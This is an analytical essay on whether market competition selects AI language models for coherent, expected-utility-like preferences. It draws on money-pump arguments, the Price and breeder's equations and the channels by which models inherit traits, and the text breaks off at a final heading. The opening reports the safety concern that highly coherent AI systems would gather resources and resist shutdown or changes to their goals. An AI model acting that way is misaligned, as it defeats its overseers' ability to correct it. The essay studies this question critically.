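# Whether AI models inherit coherent preferences from their predecessors, and how strongly competition selects for them

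## What coherence is and why competition is said to produce it

An agent's preferences are coherent to the degree that its choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes, with no cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and no reversals when someone rewords the same options. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its standard form in the 1940s, as a theory of rational choice under risk. Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have applied it to AI, and some expect advanced systems to become highly coherent. They worry that such a system would tend to gather resources for its goals and resist attempts to shut it down or change them.

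Competition is one reason people give for expecting AI systems to become coherent. A system that chooses incoherently wastes money and time, so more coherent rivals should replace it. This argument relies on selection, which can spread a trait only if individuals differ in it, offspring resemble their parents in it, and it affects how many offspring individuals leave. It is an empirical question whether any of these conditions holds for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

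### Coherent preferences

Suppose an academic in 1955 must choose among three contracts, an example from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The theory covers choices among these and also among lotteries over them, such as a coin toss between A and C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms:

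- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble at the same odds between Y and Z, whatever Z is.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to it.

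An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery X that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, that quantity is

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

If the academic's choices fit u(A) = 10, u(B) = 6 and u(C) = 0, a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C has an expected utility of 7, so she takes it over a guaranteed B. If the chances are 50% each, the expected utility is 5, so she takes B.

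She need not do this arithmetic or have a utility function in her head. The theorem is about the pattern of her choices, which is why people say that an agent acts *as if* it maximised expected utility. It also doesn't restrict what she wants, so someone with the opposite tastes could be just as coherent.

An agent either satisfies the axioms or doesn't, and every real agent violates them somewhere, so it is more useful to measure how coherent an agent is. For language models, this measure has to include consistency across wordings, because a model that picks A over B under one phrasing and B over A under another has no single ranking for a utility function to represent. Researchers estimate coherence by giving a model many such choices and checking how well one ranking fits its answers.

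### A money pump

The money pump is the usual argument that incoherence has a cost. In Gustafsson's example, an academic holds contract A, but her preferences are circular. She prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap. She trades A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves her with her original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. This works as long as she prefers each new contract to the old one by more than the fee.

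Foresight would protect her from this sequence of offers but not from every sequence, because the fault lies in her circular preferences. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one, accept the first swap, refuse the second, and stop at C without having bought back what she already had. Gustafsson grants this and changes the offers. The dean first lets her pay a fee to keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that too, he offers a straight swap of A for C. She knows she would take C at the last step, so she would take B at the step before, since she prefers B to C. Her first choice is therefore between A minus the fee and B. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so she pays for something that was already hers.

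Circular preferences can waste a person's resources even when nobody exploits them. In a 2007 talk (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person drives in circles, wasting time and fuel.

The argument is weaker for completeness. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes *indifference* from a *preferential gap* using the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who was indifferent between the two would choose the egg if someone added a dollar to it. Many people would still be unable to rank them, which means they have a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no utility function represents it. It might trade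 the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, leaving it worse off, but its preferences don't force it to. It can avoid this by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. That policy blocks every money pump for completeness, and under modest assumptions it never requires the agent to act against a preference. The essay adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

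I think this objection succeeds against the strong claim that any agent that falls short of expected-utility maximisation must lose resources. It doesn't undermine the money-pump argument against strictly cyclic preferences. So if competition selects against anything here, it selects against cycles and reversals, while preference gaps may well persist indefinitely.

### The argument from competition

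Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Incoherent systems lose resources, by paying for trades that take them nowhere or by undoing their own work.
2. Systems that lose resources drop out, and new systems take their places.
3. The new systems are on average more coherent than the ones they replace.
4. This repeats until the surviving systems are highly coherent.

Most parts of the argument come from Omohundro. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) argues that self-improvement drives systems towards von Neumann's model of a rational economic agent, and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) extends the argument to tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. In the *AGI-08 Talk* based on the second paper, he said that economics and evolution also push agents towards rational behaviour from outside, because adversaries can take an agent's money by exploiting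 its irrationalities, and competing species gain by exploiting one another's.

Omohundro also described a limit to that pressure, which later accounts tend to omit. Economics and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. His example was a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Selection would have removed the habit if birds had evolved among shiny bumpers. He expected AI systems to go further than animals because a system able to rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited and repair them in advance. His claim of convergence therefore depends mostly on self-modification, whereas the argument from competition relies on outside pressure, which lacks this foresight.

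*Agency and Coherence*, a short post, illustrates the argument from competition with simple replicators, each with a random set of reflexes. Those whose reflexes undo each other's effects waste effort and leave fewer copies. The pressure grows once coherent replicators are common, because they seek out incoherent ones to exploit, whereas a lifeless environment exploits incoherence only by chance. The post notes that machine-learning models mostly train without such opponents and so face weaker pressure.

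A commenter under that post showed how the first premise can fail. Suppose a perfectly coherent agent takes 1 unit of time per step, and a sloppier one takes 0.99 units but makes an error on 1% of steps. The sloppier agent has a better-than-even chance of completing a task of up to 68 steps without a mistake (0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505), and when it does, it finishes first. On short tasks, then, coherence may not be worth the extra time.

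Many economists justify assuming that agents are rational by supposing that competition eliminates irrational ones. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) gives an example in which the rational agents are eliminated instead. Of two ferries, all the rational passengers board the better-maintained one, while the irrational passengers spread themselves over both. If the better-maintained ferry happens to sink, all the survivors are irrational. The example is contrived, but rational agents do tend to make the same choice, so one piece of bad luck can eliminate them together.

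In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, claimed only that the pressure toward coherence is "non-zero". Katja Grace, the page's main author, argued that this pressure can lead a system to change itself only if the system can detect its own incoherence, faces a realistic chance of a loss large enough to make the problem a priority, cares about that loss, and can alter its preferences. Similar conditions apply to an outside party, such as the developer. If they aren't met, the incentive to become more coherent has no effect. The group concluded that the pressure might, for all anyone knows, be so weak as to be "often irrelevant".

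In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that anyone who dismisses selection among AI systems as negligible must show either that it will not happen or that it will be weak. It would be weak, he argued, only if all three of these conditions held: slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. He also counted a company's deliberate choice of its most competitive model as natural selection, which makes nearly all industrial AI development an instance of it. That may be a fair use of the term, but it does not settle which traits the process favours.

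*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection of this general kind can work on language models. Twenty agents worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of those of profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each token of output (a token is a word or part of one) and did not penalise errors, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. With no selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant over ten runs but may reflect a bias in the rewording itself.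 The experiment did not measure coherence, but it shows that a market selects for the behaviour it rewards and for any traits that happen to accompany that behaviour.

A separate objection to what people conclude from the argument is that even a perfectly coherent system need not be *goal-directed*, in the ordinary sense of steering the world towards some end. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose point AI Impacts takes up, observed that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history of behaviour above all others. A robot that twitches on the floor for ever could be maximising the utility of twitching. Grace accepted the logic but doubted that it matters much in practice. A creature that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones, depending on the moment, will more probably settle on twelve than start to value twitching, and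 it will then waste less and pursue balls more effectively. I find this plausible as a tendency, but it is a guess about how systems change, and no theorem supports it. Shah's point also implies that coherence can be tested only relative to a fixed list of outcomes, such as money gained or tasks completed.

### How developers make and replace a language model

Early chatbots answered a prompt and stopped. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects, so they make choices that can waste resources. The source of their dispositions depends on how developers build them.

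The first stage is pretraining. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which start out random. The developer feeds the network text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text. The procedure does not directly reward a stable ranking of outcomes. The people who wrote the text wanted incompatible things, and predicting it well means imitating each of them where the context calls for it.

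Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the network further on a much smaller body of chosen material, usually beginning with examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a model trained to predict human ratings, or from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. One commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post sceptical that deep learning produces utility maximisers, expected post-training to give models narrower and sharper objectives than prediction does. The commenter was unsure whether it would stop a model's behaviour in one context from working against its behaviour in another, which is the part of coherence that matters here.

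A released model usually stays fixed. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime. Developers make improvements by releasing a new model. This may be a point release, made by giving the same pretrained network more post-training, or a new generation, pretrained from fresh random weights, so that nothing passes directly through the old weights. The developer tests the new model, starts selling it, moves customers to it and eventually withdraws the older one, which may still be selling well.

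The second and third premises therefore don't hold as automatically for AI models as they do for replicators. Incoherence can get a model replaced only if it affects something that customers or developers notice, and a replacement built from new weights need not resemble the model whose success funded it. The argument requires that models differ in coherence, that successors inherit some of the difference, that the difference affects which models succeed, and that there are enough rounds for small gains to add up. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, shows how the first three conditions combine in a single round. Pilgrim and colleagues could set the number of rounds at 25 and replace bankrupt agents within each one, while AI companies release only a few model generations a year.

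## Heritability and the response to selection

Evolutionary biologists have long asked what a population must be like for selection to change it, and their answers cover more than living things. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their traits.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
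3. Heritable fitness: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

A population evolves for as long as it meets all three conditions. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so culture can carry a trait from parent to offspring just as genes can. He didn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. But the members of the population must reproduce. In the theory of life's origins that Lewontin described, the first organic molecules varied, but natural selection could not act on them because each formed afresh from simpler chemicals and none served as a template for the next. A language model that starts from new random weights may be in a similar position, unless something other than the weights links it to its predecessor.

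The philosopher of science Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the third condition is too strict. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and tall parents have tall offspring. Average height rises in the next generation even if height then stops mattering and everyone has equally many offspring. In that case height was heritable and fitness was not. His sharper version therefore concerns one trait at a time, in a population whose generations do not overlap. These conditions are enough for natural selection to change the trait:

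- The trait varies.
- The trait covaries with the number of offspring, partly because the trait itself makes a difference to that number.
- The trait is heritable, and inheritance has no bias in one direction.

The causal requirement rules out two cases that can look like selection for a trait. Individuals with a high value of the trait may leave more offspring by luck, which is drift, or because the trait accompanies another one that causes their success. If the most coherent models are also the best programmers, and customers pay only for programming, average coherence may rise even though the market is selecting for programming skill. Coherence would then stop rising as soon as developers found a way to get the skill without it.

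Godfrey-Smith stressed that his assumption about generations is a simplification. If every individual splits into two but type A does so twice as fast as type B, type A takes over even though every individual has two offspring. When generations overlap, fitness therefore has to be a rate of reproduction, because counting offspring can miss selection. The same would hold for AI models if one developer released successors faster than its rivals and each model had more than one successor.

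### What heritability measures

To measure heritability, plot one point for each parent, with the parent's score on the horizontal axis and the average score of its offspring on the vertical axis, and draw the straight line that best fits the points. Heritability is the slope of that line:

h² = Cov(Z′, Z) / Var(Z)

Here Z is a parent's score and Z′ is the average score of its offspring. The variance, Var(Z), is the average squared distance of the parents' scores from their mean. The covariance, Cov(Z′, Z), multiplies each parent's distance from the parental mean by its offspring's distance from the offspring mean, and averages the products. It is positive when high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring offspring. If h² is 0.3, a parent that scores 0.10 above average has offspring that score, on average, 0.03 above average. (The small 2 is a convention of the notation and not an instruction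 to square the slope.)

Geneticists also define heritability as the share of a trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. Heywood (2005), in *An exact form of the breeder's equation*, argued that this share approximates the slope, and not the other way around. Language models have no genes, so only the slope definition makes sense for them.

In ordinary genetics the slope lies between 0 and 1, but Godfrey-Smith noted that it need not in other kinds of inheritance. Offspring could exaggerate their parents' differences, giving a slope above 1, or reverse them, giving a negative slope. He thought reversal might be common in culture. For example, if a developer responded to complaints about one flattering model by making the next unusually blunt, selection in favour of flattery would reduce it.

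In everyday English, "heritable" suggests "inborn", but a trait can be either one without the other. Children usually speak their parents' language, so across the world's population a child's language is easy to predict from its parents', even though no one is born knowing a language. Genes build human arms, but nearly everyone has two, and most of the exceptions come from accidents, so the number of arms has a heritability close to zero. Confusing the two ideas has affected how people think about human differences. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, connect Lewontin's papers on the problems with heritability to his fight against biological determinism, the view that biology fixes how people turn out.

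If every individual has the same value of a trait, Var(Z) is zero and the slope is undefined. This matters for AI because models share many traits. Every leading language model writes grammatical English, and every successor will too, but that is no evidence that successors inherit grammar from their predecessors, because they could each learn it separately from the same kind of text. Likewise, if all models were equally coherent in every generation, we couldn't infer that models inherit coherence, and selection would have no differences to act on.

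According to Godfrey-Smith, selection requires parents and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. Suppose a model and its successor give the same answer to 95% of a set of questions. If the successor also agrees 95% of the time with an older model from a rival company, the first figure isn't evidence of strong inheritance.

### The Price equation

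An equation named after George Price brings these ingredients together. For any trait z, the change in its average from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(z′ − z)

where w is relative fitness, meaning an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average, z′ is the average score of an individual's offspring, and E_w is an average that counts each parent in proportion to its offspring.

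The covariance is the selection term, the amount by which the average would change if every offspring matched its parent exactly. The rest is the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and their own parents. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any mechanism of inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it by weighting each type by its fitness, subtracting the old average, and rearranging.

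In a hypothetical example, three models with coherence scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 produce 20%, 30% and 50% of the next generation, respectively. Each offspring's score is halfway between its parent's score and the three models' average of 0.70.

| Model | Score z | Share of next generation | Relative fitness w | Offspring score z′ | Offspring minus parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
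| B | 0.70 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Weighting each model by its share of the next generation gives an average score of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.73, so selection raises the mean by 0.03. The transmission term is 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.015. It is negative because the successful model C's loss has more weight than the unsuccessful model A's equal gain. The realised gain is 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.015, and the new generation averages 0.715.

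The transmission term can also include transmission bias, a change between parents and offspring that doesn't depend on which parents succeeded. Suppose the developers also improve their training methods, so that every offspring scores 0.04 higher than it otherwise would. The average then rises by 0.055, of which selection accounts for only 0.015. An observer who saw only the averages might credit competition with the whole rise. Separating the two effects requires knowing which models founded the next generation and how their offspring compare with those of the other models.

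Biased inheritance can also hide selection. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Twelve people have wealth of 2, 1.67 or 1.33, four at each level. The rich have more children, and wealth has a heritability of about three-quarters, but children tend to end up poorer than their parents. Selection on its own would raise the average from 1.67 to 1.78, but this bias exactly cancels the rise, and the next generation again has four people at each level. This is why Godfrey-Smith's conditions exclude biased inheritance.

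A second example from Godfrey-Smith involves no general downward push. Three individuals have a height of 1 and three have a height of 2. Five of the six have one offspring each, exactly as tall as the parent. The sixth, a tall one, has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Tall parents have more offspring, and their offspring are taller on average, but the next generation has six short members and six tall ones, so the average height stays at 1.5. The population's heritability gives too much weight to parents that left few offspring. Similarly, a slope estimated across all AI model releases could mislead if the market leader's successors resembled it less than other models' successors resembled theirs.

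### The breeder's equation

If inheritance follows a straight line and offspring fall back towards their parents' generation average, the Price equation simplifies to the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the response to selection, and S is the selection differential, the average score of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives the equation in one step, since the expected average of the offspring is the old average plus h² times S. For the three models, S is 0.03 and h² is 0.5, so R is again 0.015.

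S depends on the units of the trait, so a value of 0.03 is hard to compare with selection on price or speed. Walsh (2016), in lecture notes on quantitative genetics, recommends dividing S by the trait's standard deviation, the typical distance of an individual from the average. The three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the selection differential is about 0.37 standard deviations.

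Heywood split the total change in the Price equation into five parts, only one of which, h²S, appears in the breeder's equation. Three of the others are forms of transmission bias, and the last is a spurious response that arises when fitness and offspring scores vary together in a way that the parents' scores do not explain. When those four parts are small, breeders can predict the response to selection from heritability (h²) and the selection differential (S) alone. Nobody has shown that they are small for AI models, whose developers deliberately change the training process with every generation.

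Gains under the breeder's equation accumulate over generations. The three models' successors average 0.715, and their offspring fall back towards 0.715 rather than 0.70. If S stays at 0.03, the average is 0.73 after two rounds and 0.85 after ten. Keeping S at 0.03 requires new variation in every generation, because selection would otherwise use up the differences it acts on.

In animals, heritability below 1 usually means that some of a parent's advantage comes from its circumstances, such as good food in its first year, and disappears in the offspring. The rest comes from genes, which the offspring inherit and can pass on. The part that survives the first generation therefore tends to survive later ones too, so the population's new average persists.

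### How low fidelity caps the total gain

Offspring may fall back towards a fixed score instead of the current population average. Suppose a company trains each new model with the same method, which would produce a score of 0.70 on its own. A successor might keep part of its parent's advantage over that score, perhaps because some of its training data came from the parent, but lose the rest. Since 0.70 stays fixed as the population average changes, earlier gains fade over successive generations.

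Let D be the amount by which the current average exceeds the method's fixed value. Selection raises it to D + S, and transmission keeps a share h² of that total, so

next D = h²(D + S)

Starting from zero, D is h²S after one generation, h²S + (h²)²S after two, and so on. Each generation's contribution shrinks by a factor of h² every time it passes on. If h² is below 1, the total approaches

h²S / (1 − h²)

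and stops there, because each round of transmission then loses exactly as much as each round of selection adds. For the three models, the average goes from 0.70 to 0.715, 0.7225 and 0.726, and never exceeds 0.73 however many rounds follow. The breeder's equation would have taken it past 0.73 in the third round.

The cap is very sensitive to fidelity. The figures below are gains in standard deviations, for a steady selection differential of 0.5 standard deviations.

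| h² | Gain after 1 generation | Gain after 10, fixed value | Limit, fixed value | Gain after 10, breeder's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Tripling h² from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the first generation's gain by three and the limit on the total gain by 21. At 0.3, selection achieves almost all of its total gain within three generations, and that gain is a fifth of a standard deviation, too small to notice without a large sample. At 0.9, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, which would put the average model beyond nearly every member of the original population, but reaching half that limit takes seven generations.

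The two assumptions give the same gain in the first generation, so an experiment on one parent generation and its offspring cannot distinguish them. Godfrey-Smith's version of the Price equation shows why. Heritability is only the slope of the line relating offspring to parents. Under the breeder's equation, the line's height shifts as the population moves, while with a fixed training method it stays the same. Distinguishing the two takes a longer series of generations or a period without selection for the trait. At h² = 0.3, 97% of an accumulated gain disappears within three generations of selection ending if the training method is fixed, whereas all of it remains under the breeder's equation.

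Developers change their methods, so no real model line has a permanently fixed value. A better method raises the level to which successors return, but that rise is transmission bias, not a response to selection, unless the developer chose the method because more coherent models had succeeded with it. If developers copy the methods behind successful models, later models inherit those methods too, and the heritability of their traits would be higher than an estimate based on weights and data alone.

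### Yudkowsky on corporations

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies similar reasoning to Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger argued that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that these conditions may produce only a tiny amount of selection, which will not build anything.

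Corporations compete for limited resources, and some go bankrupt while others spin off new companies, but Yudkowsky doubted that spin-offs resemble their parents closely enough for much selection to accumulate. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren do not much resemble it, he argued, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most, because the effects of anything earlier have been lost. This is a rougher version of the fidelity cap. DNA, by contrast, copies with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread, and DNA preserves it long enough for another gene that depends on it to appear afterwards. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into their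 history.

He accepted that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, so the companies people observe are more competent than the ones that were founded. But he compared them to stars, which never develop machinery for burning longer. Stars that burn out early are less likely to be in tonight's sky, but new stars do not copy the long-lived ones. Godfrey-Smith makes a related point about a disease that kills more of one type than another before any have reproduced, and counts such culling as at most a part of evolution by natural selection. Customers who abandon an erratic model similarly raise the average coherence of the models in use. If successors inherit nothing, the effect ends when the surviving models are retired.

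Yudkowsky thinks the complex features of companies come mostly from the people who design them. Specifying such a feature may take hundreds of bits of information, and selection through bankruptcy adds only a handful. Language models are at least as much a product of design as companies are, which suggests that researchers who want to know why a model is coherent should look at its training before they look at market competition.

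Two of Yudkowsky's points concern the selection term. Fitness in the Price equation is relative, so a gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species does not spread, because every rival gene benefits equally. Similarly, a coherent AI model that made the public trust all chatbots would gain no advantage over its competitors. Selection also depends on covariance, which can be tiny even when the correlation is perfect. Yudkowsky imagined self-replicating nanodevices that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, one of which has a heritable defect that cuts the time to 999.99999 seconds. The defect correlates perfectly with faster copying but hardly becomes more common. Selection for coherence would likewise be weak if leading models differ very little in coherence, or if those differences barely affect sales.

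Yudkowsky concluded that evolution builds complex adaptations only when a population has all of the following: replication, substantial variation in characteristics, substantial variation in reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, high-fidelity inheritance over long periods, frequent births that replace a large part of the population, and many repetitions of this process. Lewontin required much less because he was explaining any evolutionary change, not just complex adaptations such as eyes and wings.

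Several readers objected that selection can matter without meeting the longer list of conditions. One imagined a population of nanobots that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutant whose offspring lack the circuit could start unlimited growth. Selection would have taken only one step and produced nothing complex, but the result could be a disaster. The same reader mentioned space colonisers that use up shared resources as fast as they can, which might eventually dominate the frontier even if they were very rare initially.

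The objection is right about complexity, and it shows that many successive improvements aren't needed. Inheritance still is, because the mutant nanobot is dangerous only if its descendants also lack the circuit. If half of each generation regained it, the mutant population would grow more slowly and might stop growing.

Other commenters disputed the claim about corporations. One cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans rather than companies as the things that evolve. Another replied that people understand the same business plan differently, so copies of it are unlikely to be accurate. A third pointed out that companies pass on employees, methods, documents and software, and that much of this is digital and therefore copies exactly. On that view, companies do evolve in the ordinary sense, because the frequencies of these items in the population change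 over time. A sceptic called this small-scale evolution and asked for a case in which it had produced a fundamentally new kind of company. The point about digital copying applies well to AI, where a training program or dataset can pass from one model's development to the next without error. Exact copying does not ensure that a model's preferences are passed on, however, because identical data and code can still produce different models.

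How much the objection helps the argument from competition depends on how coherent the best models already are. If some models were already highly coherent, one strong round of selection could make them the norm, as long as their copies and successors stayed coherent. If none were, competition would have to build up coherence over successive generations. The argument in its usual form describes this gradual accumulation, so it needs each generation to pass on its coherence with high fidelity. It also needs enough generations, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* stresses, however little calendar time they take.

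## What counts as a parent and an offspring among AI models

The Price equation and the breeder's equation both start from a list of parents and their offspring. Births determine that list for animals, but for products someone has to decide what counts as a parent. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* treats web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. People stopped using Microsoft's Internet Explorer, Google's Chrome did well, and Microsoft moved on to a new browser, Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Edge descends from Internet Explorer if a product's parent is the company's previous product, but from Chrome if its parent is the source of its technology. Internet Explorer's line survived in the first case and ended in the second.

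### Copies, models, companies and methods

The population could be the running copies of models. A developer serves customers by running many copies of one model, and each new copy has exactly its parent's weights. Under the same instructions it makes choices like its parent's, so heritability is 1. If the three models in the earlier example went from equal shares of all conversations to 20%, 30% and 50%, the average score would therefore rise by the full 0.03 of the selection term. But copying can never produce a score above the best model's 0.8. Copies of a single model differ only in what surrounds the weights, such as the system prompt. That was the only thing agents inherited in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

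The argument from competition requires new models, and its conclusion depends on which earlier models count as their parents. Suppose companies A, B and C have models that score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and their next models score 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. Each new model could have a single parent, its own company's previous model. But if A and B also trained their new models on text generated by C's model, then C's model is a parent too, and an observer might give it half the credit for A's and B's new models.

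| | Score | Parent's score, own company only | Parents' average, counting C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's new model | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B's new model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C's new model | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Heritability | | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Selection term | | 0 | +0.05 |
| Transmission term | | +0.04 | −0.01 |

The average rises by 0.04 on both counts. On the first, every model left one successor, so selection had no effect and the whole rise came from transmission, for example from better training. On the second, C's model contributed twice as much to the next generation as the other two together. Selection then accounts for more than the whole rise, and heritability is twice as high. The equal split between parents is also arbitrary, because nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour comes from each of its sources.

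A population of companies fits the theory less well, because a successful company mostly grows and seldom reproduces. Its trait would be the coherence of the models it currently sells, and the next release can change that completely. Training methods fit better because they consist of code, data and settings, which copy without error. A method's trait would be the average coherence of the models it produces. Heritability could then be close to 1 even if no model took anything from an earlier model's weights. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who similarly holds that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive.

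Drexler also points out that a product may combine dozens of models, each of which runs briefly for one task. The combination can have incoherent preferences even if each model's preferences are coherent. Suppose three models vote on every choice, and their rankings are A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each ranking is consistent, yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the cycle that a money pump exploits. If customers choose between such combinations, selection acts on the coherence of the combination, which developers may not reproduce when they reuse the models in a new arrangement.

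### The channels of inheritance

Hendrycks set a low bar for retention, his term for the resemblance between one generation of AI systems and the next. Copying or modifying a system is enough, and so is building one that imitates its predecessors. He argued that even training from scratch retains something, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that have worked well. That is true, but these routes pass on different things.

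Copied weights carry everything that training has built up, including dispositions that nobody has noticed. Point releases, fine-tuned models and merged models all inherit this way, though further training may overwrite part of what they inherited.

Training data can pass on any trait that shows in a predecessor's outputs. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when a developer uses an older model to write examples for a new one, and sometimes it happens because the web now contains a great deal of text written by models. *Instrumental succession* likens pretraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive characteristics that their parents acquired during life. Models absorb the ways of writing that are common in their training text, whether people or other models wrote it, so a model's fitness depends partly on how much text it produces. A cheap model that puts a lot of text on the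 web could influence later models more than a better one that works on private documents. Coherence may be hard to inherit this way, because it is a pattern across many choices and the training text mixes the choices of many models and people.

A developer who reuses a predecessor's code and training recipe repeats the conditions that produced its traits. Two models trained with the same recipe could be equally coherent and still rank some outcomes differently, so a new model might inherit its predecessor's degree of coherence without inheriting all of its preferences.

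Written specifications are documents in which a developer describes how its models should behave. They carry content that people can put into words, such as a preference for honesty over flattery. They pass on coherence only if the document resolves conflicts between its principles consistently and training makes the model follow it. A successor trained on the same document inherits from the document, not directly from its predecessor. If the predecessor was unusually coherent for some other reason, the successor does not inherit that advantage unless the developer works out the reason and writes it down.

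Shared staff and evaluations affect which models a developer releases. Researchers who move between projects or companies bring habits and standards with them. A test that every model must pass before release makes successive models alike without passing anything from one to the next. If rival companies use the same tests, a model will resemble its predecessor no more than it resembles its competitors, which by Godfrey-Smith's standard is not evidence of inheritance. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) goes further, claiming that modern AI systems naturally lack heritable variation because optimisation drives models towards the same solution.

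A single model can inherit through all five channels, with a different parent in each. It may take code from its predecessor, an architecture from another company's paper, and training text from a competitor's model. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe this with terms from the study of culture. Inheritance is *vertical* when traits come only from a few parents in the previous generation, *horizontal* when they come from members of the same generation, and *oblique* when they come from older members that are not parents. Strictly vertical inheritance produces a tree whose branches stay separate. Horizontal and oblique inheritance connect the branches, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as these connections increase.

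In the example of the three companies, average coherence rose quickly when A and B learned from C's model, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.20 to 0.04. This suggests that borrowing from competitors can spread an existing advantage in a single round, but also reduces the differences that selection would need in the next round. Borrowing therefore works much better for spreading coherence that some model already has than for building it up gradually.

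### Family trees of open models

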